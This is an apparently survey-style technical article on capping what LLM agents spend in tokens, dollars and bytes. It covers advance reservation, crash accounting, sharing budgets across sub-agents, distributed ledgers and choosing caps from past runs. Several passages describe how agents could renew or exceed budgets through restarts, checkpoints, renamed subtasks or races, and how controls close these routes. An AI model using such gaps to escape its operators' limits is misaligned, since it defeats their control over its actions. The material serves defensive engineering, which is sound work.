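Hidden reasoning can break the premise that c ≤ q. In *Token Budgets*, the independent researcher Sajjad Khan states that providers bill for reasoning tokens that the output limit doesn't cover, and that these can number 5 to 50 times the visible output tokens. The earlier reply had 8,000 hidden reasoning tokens and a 200-token answer. If the input was 10,000 tokens and the output limit of 1,000 covered only the answer, the gateway would reserve 11,000 tokens for a call that uses 18,200.

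Khan's statement is probably too general. Some providers include reasoning in the output limit, and in those cases the quote holds. Operators have to check this for each model they use. If the limit covers only visible text but the provider offers a separate limit on reasoning tokens, the quote should include both limits. A setting that only selects low or high effort does not give the gateway a number to reserve.

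The input count can also be too low. A provider may change its tokenizer, or add text to a request after it arrives, for example by expanding the tool descriptions. In Khan's measurements, the worst undercount was by a factor of 1.88, on requests with nested tool descriptions. His default estimator for Anthropic's models has a safety factor of 2, which leaves little room for a worse case than the ones he tried. He also ran a simplified Python simulation that reserved before each call but used a cruder estimate, and it overspent with two providers because its reservations were too small.

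If a usage report exceeds the quote, Chen and colleagues' gateway records the violation, sends no further calls and ends the run. This prevents a faulty quote from causing the same loss repeatedly, but it doesn't undo the excess, and they don't claim that the bound holds for such a run.

A usage report that is too low causes a less visible failure, because the gateway then returns tokens to the budget that the call really used. Khan cites four bug reports about missing or incorrect usage data in Pydantic AI, an agent framework. To estimate the effect, he simulated sessions with a cap of $0.02, using the reserved and actual costs of 1,000 real calls:

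| Share of the true cost that the provider reports | Sessions over the cap | Average excess over the cap |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0 of 1,000 | 0% |
| One half | 666 of 1,000 | 13.9% |
| One fifth | 1,000 of 1,000 | 137.9% |
| One tenth | 1,000 of 1,000 | 354.4% |

The gateway can't detect underreporting from its own ledger, because the ledger contains only the figures that providers report. In the simulation's one-fifth case, comparing the ledger with the true bill after every three calls reduced overspending, but 593 sessions still exceeded the cap, by 22.9% on average. Such frequent comparison requires billing data within minutes, which many operators don't have. The simulation can't show how often providers underreport, or by how much.

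An operator who distrusts the usage reports can also skip refunds and charge every call its full quote. The cap then no longer depends on the reports, but the agent gets much less work done on the same budget. A dollar budget also requires the quoted prices to match the provider's, so a price rise in the middle of a task can break the cap.

### When the outcome of a call is unknown

Sometimes no usage report arrives. Many programs receive a reply as a stream, piece by piece, with the usage figures at the end. If the program cancels the stream midway, it may never receive them. The gateway's machine can also crash after sending a request. In either case the provider may have done none of the work, some of it or all of it.

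*Agent libOS* divides crashes into three cases by what the runtime finds in its records when it restarts:

- If there is no record of an intended call, the runtime never sent one, and the budget doesn't change.
- If there is a record and the runtime can establish that it hadn't sent the call, it releases the reservation.
- If it may have sent the call, the outcome is unknown. The runtime charges the full reservation unless it has a better measurement, and it doesn't send the call again automatically.

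The runtime never treats a timeout, a missing reply or a dead process as evidence that the call didn't run. Some providers keep a receipt, which the runtime may look up later to establish what happened.

In the example above, suppose the gateway crashes after sending call A and before sending B. Under this rule, it restarts with 88,000 tokens charged. If A really used 11,000, the agent loses 7,000 tokens of its budget. If the gateway released the reservation instead, the ledger would show 70,000, and the gateway would admit another 30,000 tokens of calls. The true total could then reach 118,000. Each further crash could leave another call uncharged, so with repeated crashes the agent might never run out of budget.

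The rule works only because the runtime saves the reservation before it sends the call. If it sent the call first, a crash before the save would leave the ledger without a call that the provider bills. When the reservation is saved first, a crash before sending leaves a reservation for a call that never went out, which at worst wastes part of the budget.

Chen and colleagues keep an unknown cost as a pending reservation instead of charging it at once. Either way, other calls can't use those tokens. A pending reservation is easier to correct if the provider's record arrives later, but until then the gateway may have to hold back further calls.

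Charging the maximum for calls that time out can use up a budget quickly on an unreliable connection. Five timeouts, each quoted at 18,000 tokens, would use 90,000 of a 100,000-token budget, possibly without producing a reply. A retry also needs its own reservation, since the provider may bill for both attempts.

### Does reserving in advance work in practice?

Khan tested advance reservation by reproducing a failure that a user had reported, in which an agent got stuck in a loop of failed retries. The agent used Claude Sonnet 4 and had a cap of $0.02. Khan ran the test 30 times each with his own library, which reserves budget before each call, and with five existing controls. All five controls exceeded the cap in every run, while his library never did.

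Three of those controls were step limits in the agent frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. They don't count money, but Khan included them because operators use them as cost limits. The other two, a callback added to LangGraph and a gateway called LiteLLM, are a more informative comparison. Both tracked spending but checked it after each call, so they let through the call that crossed the cap.

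The 30 runs are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they were nearly identical. Khan had set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. He notes that a cautious reader should treat each set of 30 as a single observation. He bases his main claim on a separate test of 160 runs with two models at four temperatures, in which the library never overshot and made no false refusals.

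A four-line Python counter that used the same cost estimates as the library also stayed within the cap in all 30 runs. For a single agent, the benefit therefore comes from reserving a sufficiently high estimate before each call. The library also makes certain programming mistakes impossible, such as spending the same budget twice, which matters mainly when several sub-agents share a budget. Ye and Tan's software did as well as the library in a test with Claude Haiku 4.5 and a $0.02 cap. Both allowed one call and refused the second in advance, so Ye and Tan's implementation is stricter than their formal definition.

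A program can also avoid overshooting by doing nothing. In another test with a cap of $0.0054, both Khan's library and Ye and Tan's software stopped all 30 runs before sending any calls. A test of a budget therefore has to report how much work the agent completed as well as how often it overshot. Khan's workloads were all retry loops, and he hasn't tested the method on agents that search document collections or summarise long texts.

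### The price of a safe quote

A quote that is never too low is usually too high. Khan compared three ways of estimating a call's cost:

| Estimator | Amount reserved ÷ actual cost | Added delay per call |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes with a fixed safety margin | 2.51 median, 6.20 mean | Negligible |
| Bytes with an adaptive margin | 2.11 median | Negligible |
| Count by the model's own tokenizer | About 1.0 to 1.1 | 0.94 to 1.75 seconds on average |

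The first estimator uses the number of bytes in the text as an upper bound on the number of tokens, since each token covers at least one byte. The estimate is safe, but it is wasteful because most tokens cover several bytes. The mean is far above the median because some calls had very large reservations. In a separate comparison, calls used 25.5% of the money reserved by the fixed estimator and 47.5% of the money reserved by the adaptive one.

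The tokenizer's count is much more accurate but requires a round trip before every call, which adds between one and a half and three minutes to a task of 100 calls. Even a perfect input count can't predict the length of the reply, so ratios near 1 probably depend on replies that come close to their limit or are short compared with the input. An agent with a generous output limit and brief replies would have ratios further from 1.

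Khan calculates that 1,000 sessions a day averaging $0.50 each could require reserving $3,000 for $500 of actual spending. This matters most for prepaid accounts. Unused reserved money is released after each call, so an operator who pays afterwards loses none of it, but the agent can run fewer calls at once.

Over-reservation also leaves part of the budget unused at the end. Khan connected his library to Rig, an agent framework written in Rust, and gave it 40 small tasks with a cap of $0.05. The agent completed 22 tasks for $0.0404, and the library refused the other 18. The average completed task had cost about $0.0018, so the remaining $0.0096 would have paid for roughly five more. But the library was reserving 5.64 times the actual cost, or about $0.0104 per task, which was more than remained. Reserving in advance can therefore leave almost the full amount of one reservation unspent, while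 checking after each call risks exceeding the cap by the cost of a call.

Chen and colleagues take this into account when they work out how large a budget a past run would have needed. If the run made m calls one after another, with costs c_1 to c_m and quotes q_1 to q_m, their formula reduces to

Y = max over j of (c_1 + … + c_(j−1) + q_j).

The budget has to cover everything spent before each call plus that call's full quote. For example, an agent might make three calls with 9,000, 11,000 and 13,000 input tokens, each with a reply of 1,000 tokens and an output limit of 16,000. The calls use 36,000 tokens in total, but the agent needs a budget of at least 51,000, because it has already spent 22,000 before the third call and that call's quote is 29,000 (13,000 input tokens plus the 16,000 limit). With an output limit of 2,000, it would need only 37,000. Choosing a realistic output limit can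 reduce the required budget more than improving the input estimate.

Two kinds of call are especially hard to quote closely. For models that reason at length, Khan observed reservations of 12 to 40 times the actual cost. Calls with cached input are also hard to quote in dollars, because the gateway can't be sure in advance that the provider will still have the text in its cache. In the hundred-turn run from the first section, the last call sends 203,000 input tokens. With caching, it costs the same as 22,100 tokens at full price, but a safe quote has to assume full price for all 203,000, about nine times as much. If the provider charges extra for storing text in the cache, the quote has to include that charge too.

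### Uploads and downloads

Reservation also works for bytes, and the operator has more control over them. A gateway that a file passes through can count the bytes and stop the transfer at the reserved amount, so it can enforce c ≤ q itself. With a model call, closing the connection doesn't necessarily stop the provider from generating and billing.

Khan's experiments and those by Chen and colleagues measure only money and tokens, and the main results of *Agent libOS* concern task success and unauthorised actions. None of these results shows how well reservations keep byte use under a cap.

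An upload of known size is the simplest case. Suppose an agent has 40 MB left in its egress budget and wants to send a 30 MB file. The quote is the file's size plus a margin for headers and resent packets, perhaps 5%, so the gateway reserves 31.5 MB. If the meter shows 30.9 MB at the end, the gateway returns 0.6 MB to the budget. The file could grow between the quote and the transfer, so the gateway should send a fixed copy of it. A very poor connection could still use up the margin, and the gateway would then cut off the upload just before the end, after using 31.5 MB on an incomplete file. A larger margin makes this less likely and takes little from the budget, since the unused part is returned.

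When an agent sends data as it is produced, such as the output of a running program, the size of the upload is not known in advance. The gateway can reserve budget in instalments of, say, 10 MB, reserving each one before the previous one runs out. If the agent has 40 MB left and the data turns out to be 55 MB, the gateway admits four instalments and then stops the transfer. Reserving the whole remaining budget at the start would block all other uploads until this one ended.

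The cap holds, but 40 MB have left the system, and the recipient can read most of a partial text file. If the budget is meant to limit leaks, it is better to save the complete output to disk first, measure it, and then treat it as an upload of known size. This prevents a partial upload but adds some delay and disk writes.

The remote server determines the size of a download. Web servers often send the size in a `Content-Length` header before the content. The gateway can use this figure as the quote, but the header may be missing or wrong, so the gateway still has to close the connection when the reservation runs out.

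Stopping a download is less exact than stopping an upload. The gateway can hold back an outgoing packet, but an incoming packet has already crossed the network when the gateway counts it. On a connection that carries 125 MB a second with a round trip of 0.1 seconds, about 12.5 MB can be on the way when the gateway closes the connection. The gateway can discard this surplus if the budget limits what reaches the agent. If the budget limits network charges, the reservation has to include the surplus, or the gateway can request the file in fixed-size sections from servers that allow this. A compressed file also needs a separate reservation for disk writes, because a 10 MB download can unpack to 1 GB.

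If the agent's program crashes during a transfer, the amount of data transferred may still be measurable, because a firewall on the host keeps counting after the agent stops. The gateway can then charge the firewall's count against the budget. If the host crashes too, that count may be lost, and the gateway has to charge the full reservation, as it would for a model call.

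## How is one budget divided among sub-agents, retries and restarts?

Reserving tokens before each call keeps a running total under a cap. This limits a task's total use only if everything the task starts counts toward the same total. Many limits apply to each agent separately, so a task can use many times one agent's allowance without any agent exceeding its limit. If an agent with an allowance of 100,000 tokens starts ten sub-agents with the same allowance, the task can use 1.1 million tokens. If each sub-agent starts ten more, the task can use 11.1 million. A restart that resets the counter to zero also adds a full allowance, so an agent that crashes and restarts five times can use 600,000 tokens.

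According to its documentation, Docker offers shared budgets because separate allowances would let a run spend the maximum cost multiplied by the number of sub-agents. Agents that list the same budget name share one budget, and a run-wide budget covers every sub-agent in the session.

### The conservation rule

When a parent agent has a budget B and gives its sub-agents b_1 to b_n, Ye and Tan require

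b_1 + b_2 + … + b_n ≤ B

for each resource. A sub-agent that starts sub-agents of its own has to divide its share by the same rule, so further delegation doesn't increase the total.

A budget has to limit what sub-agents use in total as well as what each one uses. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a security design for multi-agent systems, sets ceilings on compute cost, delegation depth and four other quantities at the start of a session. These ceilings can only fall as one agent delegates to the next. But ten sub-agents with 90,000 tokens each could together use nine times their parent's 100,000, so the whole session's use has to be counted too. The design makes the infrastructure, rather than the agents, responsible for tracking the budget.

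The parent's own consumption also belongs in the sum. A parent that gives away all of its 100,000 tokens obeys Ye and Tan's rule, but it may need another 15,000 to read the sub-agents' reports. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) therefore requires

c_A + Σ B_child ≤ B_A,

where c_A is what agent A uses itself, B_A is its budget, and the sum runs over the budgets of its sub-agents. The proof that the total stays within the top agent's budget starts at the bottom. An agent without sub-agents uses at most its budget. If the same is true of all of A's sub-agents, then A and everything below it use at most c_A + Σ B_child, which is at most B_A. Repeating this step leads up to the top agent. Retries draw on the same parent's budget, so their number doesn't affect the result. The system checks the planned division before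 the first model call, so a faulty plan costs no tokens, but this requires a plan that already lists the agents and their budgets.

Ye and Tan hold back a reserve, typically 10–15% of the budget, for coordination and unexpected costs. They suggest equal shares of the rest when nobody knows how hard the subtasks are. If the operator has an estimate ω_j of each subtask's complexity, the shares can be proportional:

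b_j = (ω_j ÷ Σ ω_k) × (B − B_reserve).

Alternatively, the sub-agents can request amounts from a coordinator, which caps the requests to prevent any agent from claiming too much.

### Fixed shares or a common pool?

Suppose a task has a budget of 100,000 tokens, with 10,000 kept in reserve and the other 90,000 divided among three sub-agents. The sub-agents need 82,000 tokens in total, but nobody knows their needs in advance.

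| Sub-agent | Tokens needed | Equal share | Share with weights 3:2:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 50,000 | 30,000 | 45,000 |
| Analyst | 20,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Writer | 12,000 | 30,000 | 15,000 |

With equal shares, the researcher stops 20,000 tokens short of what it needs, while the analyst and the writer leave 28,000 unused. The weighted shares match the agents' needs more closely, and the reserve can cover the remaining shortfall of 5,000 tokens.

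Ye and Tan reduce this waste by returning a sub-agent's unused tokens to a shared pool when it finishes. Once the analyst and the writer are done, the pool holds their 28,000 unused tokens plus the reserve of 10,000, which is more than the researcher needs. This helps only if they finish before the researcher runs out. If they have to wait for the researcher's results, only the reserve is available.

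With one common pool of 100,000 tokens, all three sub-agents finish and 18,000 tokens remain. But if one sub-agent, such as the analyst, gets stuck in a loop, it can use up the remaining tokens, and the other two have to stop as well. With equal shares, it could use no more than 30,000.

An operator can combine the two by letting all sub-agents draw on the pool and giving each one a ceiling of, say, 60,000. Docker allows this, but it stops the whole run as soon as any budget runs out. The ceiling then limits how much the analyst wastes but doesn't let the other sub-agents finish.

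Fixed shares also increase the number of tokens left unused because of over-reservation. Three separate shares can leave almost three quotes unused, compared with almost one for a common pool. With quotes of 18,000 tokens, the three shares can leave nearly 54,000 of the 90,000 tokens unused. Dividing a budget among many sub-agents therefore works best when their calls are small compared with their shares.

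### Allocation and consumption in Ye and Tan's experiment

Ye and Tan tested their conservation rule on a sequence of three agents that researched a topic, analysed the findings and wrote a report. They ran the sequence on 50 topics. The agents' budgets could total at most 100,000 tokens, and the research agent could make at most six web searches. The allocations obeyed the rule in all 50 trials, but in one trial an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it.

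Both results can be true because the rule governs what the agents receive, while the overrun concerns what one of them used. If b_i is an agent's allocation and c_i its consumption, the task stays within its budget when

Σ c_i ≤ Σ b_i ≤ B.

The conservation rule guarantees the right-hand inequality. The left-hand one follows if every agent keeps to its own share (c_i ≤ b_i), but the agent that used 56,000 tokens exceeded its share. Ye and Tan define conservation as a limit on total consumption, but in the experiment they count violations of the allocation rule. To keep that rule, a program only has to add three numbers before it hands out the shares, so zero violations in 50 trials is little evidence about how well the system limits consumption.

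The overrun happened because the monitor checked consumption after each action. If the shares had added up to the full 100,000 tokens and the other two agents had used all of theirs, the task would have consumed 116,000. A reserve of 10,000 to 15,000 tokens (10–15% of the budget) would not have covered the excess of 16,000. The ledger also has to subtract such an excess from the shared pool, or the remaining agents will receive tokens that the task no longer has. The monitor did stop the agent, and Ye and Tan count the trial as evidence that enforcement works, but keeping consumption within 40,000 tokens would have required reserving enough tokens before each call.

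The contracts also made report quality more consistent. The standard deviation of the quality scores was 1.75 with contracts and 9.07 without them. Much of that difference came from one failed run without a contract. When Ye and Tan excluded that run, the variance without contracts was only 1.4 times the variance with them.

### When several sub-agents read the same balance

Sub-agents that share a pool can all pass the same budget check before any of them reserves budget, like the two simultaneous calls in the earlier example. *Token Budgets* lists 11 reported cases of uncontrolled spending through delegation, and Khan wrote a small program that reproduces the race. In the program, three sub-agents using Claude Haiku 4.5 run at once and share a cap of 60 units of $0.00001 each. The program estimates that each call will cost 31 units, and the actual cost is 23.

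The unsafe version checks the balance before a call and records the usage afterwards. While one sub-agent waits for the model's reply, Python runs the next one, which still reads a balance of 60 units. All three conclude that a 31-unit call fits, and together they use 69 units. This happened in all 30 runs.

A lock prevents the race by letting only one sub-agent at a time check the balance and reserve its 31 units. The next sub-agent finds 29 units left and can't start a call. Khan's locked version refused the other two calls immediately. If they had waited, one of them could have run, because the first call settled at 23 units and left 37.

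Khan also wrote a version in Rust, a programming language in which each value has a single owner. Passing a value to a sub-agent transfers ownership, and the compiler then rejects any attempt by the sender to use it. Rust exempts some simple types, such as ordinary numbers, by copying them automatically, so Khan defined a budget type that it can't copy. Spending from a budget uses up the old value and returns a smaller one, while splitting it uses up the parent and returns two parts with the same total. Khan then tried to write the careless program in three ways: giving one budget to two sub-agents, cloning it, and using the parent's budget after a split. The compiler rejected all three before they could run.

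| Version | Cap in units | Runs over the cap | Average spent | Sub-agents that made a call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, no lock | 60 | 30 of 30 | 69 | 3 of 3 |
| Python, locked counter | 60 | 0 of 30 | 23 | 1 of 3 |
| Rust, budget split three ways | 60 | 0 of 30 | 0 | 0 of 3 |
| Rust, budget split three ways | 100 | 0 of 30 | 69 | 3 of 3 |
| Rust, shared budget with a lock | 60 | 0 of 30 | 1 | 1 of 3 |

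None of the three disciplined designs exceeded its cap, including the one Khan ran at two different caps. The last version spent so little because Khan gave it a much shorter prompt. At a cap of 60 units, the split gave each sub-agent 20, too few for a 31-unit reservation, so no work got done. The locked counter completed one call with the same budget.

A correctly locked counter in Python thus keeps the cap as well as Rust's types do, but the types make it harder to write a faulty program. In Python, a programmer can forget a lock, and the program will still run and may pass its tests. In further runs with caps between 50 and 100 units, the careless version overshot only when three calls together used more than the cap. A team could use it for months before someone lowered the cap or added a fourth sub-agent and it began to overshoot.

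As in Khan's other tests, the runs within each row were nearly identical, so the table shows a mechanism but not how often the race occurs in practice. The protection also has a narrow reach, since none of the 21 projects in his catalogue is written in Rust and most of the reported incidents come from Python frameworks. His Python port detects reuse of a budget only while the program runs, apart from limited help from a type checker. Even in Rust, the types protect only the bookkeeping within one program. A low estimate is still unsafe, and a second program can still spend the same money.

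### Rules against renewal

Even when a program divides a budget correctly, the total can grow if an agent gets a new share after it fails, restarts or changes its name. Both *Agent libOS* and the system by Chen and colleagues have rules to prevent this.

*Agent libOS* also counts each use against every process above the one responsible, so a restart doesn't renew the budget. Suppose a parent has 100,000 tokens and starts a sub-agent that uses 30,000 and crashes. The parent's total still includes those 30,000, so a replacement can use at most the other 70,000, even though its own counter starts at zero. This kind of accounting can also make fixed shares more flexible. Two sub-agents could each have a limit of 60,000 under a parent with 100,000, because the parent's limit would still cap their combined use at 100,000.

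A checkpoint is a saved record of an agent's state, from which an operator or an agent can start a new copy of the agent. If the copy also recovered the old balance, an agent could save its state with 40,000 tokens left, spend them, and return to the checkpoint for another 40,000. *Agent libOS* prevents this by reserving the copy's budget from what its current parent has left. If the parent has only 25,000 tokens left, the runtime can't reserve 40,000 for the copy. The runtime also doesn't restore permissions revoked since the checkpoint.

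Chen and colleagues assign budgets to subtasks. Before a run starts, a trusted program outside the agent fixes the list of subtasks and their dependencies. Each subtask receives its ordinary token grant once, when its prerequisites are complete. The program permanently records the grant under the subtask's identity, and retrying, restarting, replanning, or renaming the agent or subtask does not produce another. If a subtask has 20,000 tokens and the agent tries it six times, all six attempts share the 20,000, whereas a fresh allowance for each attempt would let them use 120,000.

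The agent can change its plan within a subtask, but it can't add a subtask with its own budget. Unused tokens normally return to the common pool only after the outside program has checked the result against the business records, such as the status of an order. The agent can't release them by announcing that it has finished. A subtask that runs out of tokens may get more only from a separate, finite recovery pool.

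The drawback is that someone has to define the subtasks and the tests for completing them in advance. This is practical for the routine business processes that Chen and colleagues have in mind, such as refunds or bookings. It is much harder for open-ended research, where the agent discovers the subtasks as it works. Charging every ancestor doesn't require a list of subtasks, so it suits open-ended work better, but it lets one subtask use tokens that later ones will need.

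All of these rules depend on recognising when new work belongs to an existing task. Docker's per-session budgets can't do this once a new session begins. The operator can instead assign each task an identifier that every restart and sub-agent inherits and that the agent can't change. The ledger then looks up the balance by task, regardless of which agent or session makes the request.

### Ledgers on several machines

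A lock works well when all sub-agents run in one program. If they run on several machines, the simplest exact solution is a central ledger that every machine checks before each call. This adds a message and a short delay to every call, and a machine that loses its connection to the ledger has to stop working.

The machines could instead keep copies of the balance and synchronise them regularly, which is faster but lets the task overshoot. If ten machines each use 200,000 tokens a minute and synchronise every 10 seconds, they can together exceed the cap by about 330,000 tokens between synchronisations. An operator who wants to limit costs may accept this with a budget of 100 million tokens, but not with a budget of 1 million. The ledger may also fail to show the overspending. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes two disconnected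 machines whose copies both show one unit left, and which both spend it. Each records a balance of zero, so when they reconnect and keep the later record, the ledger looks correct although two units were spent.

Zhu and Wang show that no protocol can remove this conflict between exactness and availability. A disconnected machine can't detect whether another machine has spent the last unit. If both are allowed to spend it, the task can exceed its budget. A machine can safely keep working while disconnected only if it already holds units that no other machine can spend. Databases have long used this approach, known as escrow, to keep shared quantities above a minimum.

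For example, a central ledger with 1 million tokens could give ten machines blocks of 50,000 each. If each call has a quote of 18,000 tokens and uses 12,000, a machine can make three calls before it needs another block. But the ten machines together hold up to 500,000 tokens, and a busy machine can't use what an idle one holds. Smaller blocks leave fewer tokens idle but require more messages, and a block smaller than 18,000 would be too small for even one call. *Token Budgets* sketches a similar leasing scheme for large services, but Khan hasn't tested it in production.

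Taking budget back from a machine that has stopped responding is the hardest part. Zhu and Wang give an example with a budget of two payments, one each for workers A and B:

1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends its payment request, but the reply gets lost.
3. The controlling program waits for a while, assumes that A has failed, and returns A's unit to the common budget.
4. B receives that unit and makes another payment.
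5. A's original payment goes through.

The task has now made three payments on a budget of two, although the allocations never added up to more than two. A longer timeout doesn't solve the problem, because the payment can always arrive later still. Like *Agent libOS*, Zhu and Wang's protocol therefore keeps the unit charged until there is better evidence. Its ledger divides the issued budget into six parts:

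issued = available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited.

Units in transit have left one machine but not yet reached another, and neither machine can spend them. Quarantined units belong to calls that may have gone through. A committed unit has been spent on a confirmed call. If the outcome of a call never becomes clear, the operator can declare its units forfeited, so nobody can ever use them. The task then gets less work done than its budget would have allowed, and the ledger records how many units were forfeited.

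Before giving a lost worker's units to another worker, the system also has to make sure the lost worker can't come back and spend them. Zhu and Wang number each generation of a budget. The gateway receives the new number first and from then on rejects new requests that carry the old one. It can't recall a request it has already accepted, so the units for that request stay in quarantine.

Budgets can also be double-counted when separate branches of a task rejoin. If two sub-agents pass their results to a shared reviewer, and both their balances refer to the same 10,000 tokens, adding the balances would give the reviewer 20,000. The protocol lets a program merge budgets only if they have no units in common.

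Zhu and Wang prove that their protocol keeps total spending within the issued budget if every call goes through the gateway and the gateway can cap the charge for each one. They also checked a small model of the protocol exhaustively and ran two processes that shared a database and crashed at chosen moments. The budget limit held in the cases they tried, and their checks detected versions with deliberate faults, including one that refunded after a timeout. They did not test the protocol with live models or in production, so its speed and the share of budget it would forfeit in ordinary use are unknown.

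Neither Khan nor Ye and Tan tested a divided byte budget. Fixed shares are the easiest way to divide an egress budget among several machines. With 30 MB for three machines, the operator can set a 10 MB firewall quota on each, and the machines don't have to communicate. No machine can then send a 12 MB file until the operator moves some of another machine's quota to it. To do this safely, the operator has to lower one quota before raising the other, because otherwise a failure between the two steps would leave the task with more than 30 MB.

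## How large should the budget be?

Dividing a budget correctly keeps a task under its cap, but someone still has to choose the cap. If it is too low, it stops legitimate tasks, often after the operator has paid for most of the work but before there is a result. If it is too high, an agent stuck in a loop can waste the whole amount, and an agent that follows an attacker's instructions can do more harm.

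Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *TokenCast*, a study of forecasting token use, give figures for part of this trade-off. They recorded 288 runs in which the model GPT-5.4 worked on 144 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. Afterwards they worked out how many of the runs would have finished under different caps:

| Cap in tokens | Runs that finish | Average tokens per run |
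|---|---|---|
| 174,000 | 30% | 155,000 |
| 234,000 | 50% | 191,000 |
| 277,000 | 60% | 210,000 |
| 440,000 | 80% | 258,000 |
| 604,000 | 90% | 281,000 |

Raising the cap from 440,000 to 604,000 tokens increases the most a run can use by 37%, but average use by only 9%, because most runs end well before either limit. The average run uses 22,500 more tokens, and 10 more runs in every 100 finish. That is about 225,000 extra tokens for each additional finished run, which cost 45 cents at $2 per million. Over the whole range that Ouyang and colleagues tested, this figure stays between 170,000 and 270,000 tokens, so even the highest cap would probably be worth it for most paying users. However, a run counts as finished when the agent reaches the point where it had originally stopped, and some of those runs won't have fixed the bug.

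This kind of calculation suits a budget meant to limit cost. When a budget is meant to limit harm, the operator has to start from the largest loss they can accept, even if the resulting budget stops some useful work.

### How much does token use vary?

Token use varies widely between tasks. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, eight models each attempted all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified four times, and the problem that used the most tokens averaged about 7 million more than the one that used the least. Token use also varies by kind of task. In the tests by Ouyang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 averaged 51,000 tokens on a set of knowledge questions, 476,000 on software bugs and 771,000 on questions about long documents. Models differ as well. When given the same bugs, Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each used over 1.5 million more tokens on average than GPT-5. An operator therefore needs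 a separate cap for each combination of model and kind of task.

A task's difficulty, as judged by people, is a weak guide to how large its budget should be. SWE-bench Verified includes experts' estimates of how long a professional developer would need for each problem. On about 11% of the problems rated at over an hour, agents used fewer tokens than they did on the average problem rated at under 15 minutes.

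Repeating the same task also gives different totals. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, the most expensive of the four runs typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, but the gap could reach a factor of 30. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) measured a median geometric standard deviation of 1.34 between repeats of a coding task. If costs follow a log-normal distribution, about two thirds of runs cost between 0.75 and 1.34 times the typical amount. The most expensive of four such runs would usually cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest, which agrees fairly well with the first study. A cap would have to be about 1.6 times the typical cost to cover 95% of the repeats of one such task. A 30-fold gap is far outside that distribution, so some tasks need a much higher cap.

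*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* also found that the spread in dollars grows almost in proportion to the average cost. A safety margin should therefore be a percentage, because a fixed margin of 50,000 tokens would be generous for a small task but negligible for a large one. Changing the task description had no measurable effect on the spread. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) repeated each of 27 tasks ten times on cleaner code and ten times on messier code. It warns that a difference of around 10% on a single task may be noise. One or two trial runs are too few to set a cap.

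The average is a poor basis for a cap because it doesn't determine how many runs will finish. If token use is spread evenly around the average, a cap at the average stops half of all runs. But suppose nine runs use 200,000 tokens each and the tenth run gets stuck in a loop and uses 4 million. The average is then 580,000, almost three times what an ordinary run needs, and a longer loop would raise it further. The 0.9 quantile, the amount that covers nine runs out of ten, is 200,000 however long the loop lasts.

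An operator could also forecast each task's use separately, but forecasts made before the start are imprecise, and agents' own advance estimates tend to be too low. Ouyang and colleagues trained a predictor on past runs to give a range that should contain the true total 90% of the time. At the start of a task, the range contained the total 82% of the time and was 752,500 tokens wide on average. After each call the predictor had more information, and its range for the remaining use was about half as wide. Forecasts are therefore more useful for ending a run early than for choosing the cap. Using the predictor to stop runs that seemed unlikely to fit within the cap reduced token use in the replay by 21% on average, and as many runs finished as under the cap alone.

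### Calibrating a cap from past runs

Chen and colleagues set the budget for each subtask from a high quantile of what earlier runs required. In outline, the method has four steps:

1. Run the agent on training tasks without any attacks, and keep the runs that completed their work and passed an independent check.
2. For each run, compute the credit it needed, which is the smallest budget that would have let the gateway admit every call.
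3. Take the 0.95 quantile of these amounts.
4. Add a margin of 2%.

This credit is usually more than the tokens used, since the gateway reserves each call's full quote, as in this run of three successive calls:

| Call | Used before the call | Quote | Credit needed | Actual use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| 2 | 8,000 | 14,000 | 22,000 | 11,000 |
| 3 | 19,000 | 18,000 | 37,000 | 13,000 |

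The run uses 32,000 tokens but needs a credit of 37,000, because the gateway would refuse the third call with anything less. A cap based on a quantile of past use would therefore stop some runs whose total use would have stayed under the cap. If an agent makes several calls at once, the credit needed is the highest total of settled usage and outstanding reservations at any point during the run.

Chen and colleagues leave out incomplete runs because nobody knows how many tokens those runs would have needed. A run that stopped at 30,000 tokens might have finished at 40,000 or at 400,000. For the same reason, the operator should record the training runs under a generous cap. If the old cap of 50,000 was too low, no successful run will have used more than that, and the new cap will be too low as well.

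Leaving out failures also removes many of the runs that use the most tokens. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* found that models generally used more tokens on problems that all eight models failed than on problems that all eight solved. Kimi K2 used about 2 million more. A cap based only on successful runs cuts such failures short, which mostly saves money, but it can also stop an agent that would eventually have solved an unusually hard task.

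For the third step, suppose there were 20 successful runs, of which 18 needed at most 55,000 tokens, one needed 61,000 and one needed 140,000. The 0.95 quantile is 61,000, and the margin raises the budget to 62,220. The 140,000-token run would not have finished under this budget. To include it, the operator would have to more than double the budget for every run.

The full method also checks the quantile against tasks that played no part in computing it. It takes the most demanding subtask of each training task and divides the tasks into five groups. It then computes the quantile from four groups and measures how far the tasks in the fifth exceed it or fall short. After each group has had its turn, these differences give a correction, which raises the estimate if too many tasks exceeded the quantile. With Ŷ as the corrected estimate and q₁ as the quote for the subtask's first call, the budget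 is

B = 1.02 × max(Ŷ, q₁),

rounded up. Including q₁ ensures that the budget always covers at least the first call.

Chen and colleagues state that the correction is empirical and gives no "distribution-free finite-sample coverage guarantee", so they don't promise that 95% of future tasks will fit within the budget. This matters because their samples are small. For airline bookings, they had 23 training tasks. If these were independent random draws, there would be a 31% chance that all of them needed less than the true 0.95 quantile.

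The correction also works only if the agent rarely fails. It treats a failed training task as needing an infinite budget, so with the 58 training tasks in banking, two failures are enough to make calibration impossible. Agents without these budgets solved only 45% of the banking test tasks. The paper doesn't report how many training tasks failed.

On 127 test tasks without attacks, the complete defence did not lower the success rate, which stayed at 76% with one model and rose from 83% to 86% with the other. Total token use changed by less than 2%. However, a subtask that exhausted its budget could continue by drawing on the separate recovery pool, so these results don't show how often the calibrated budget alone would have been too small.

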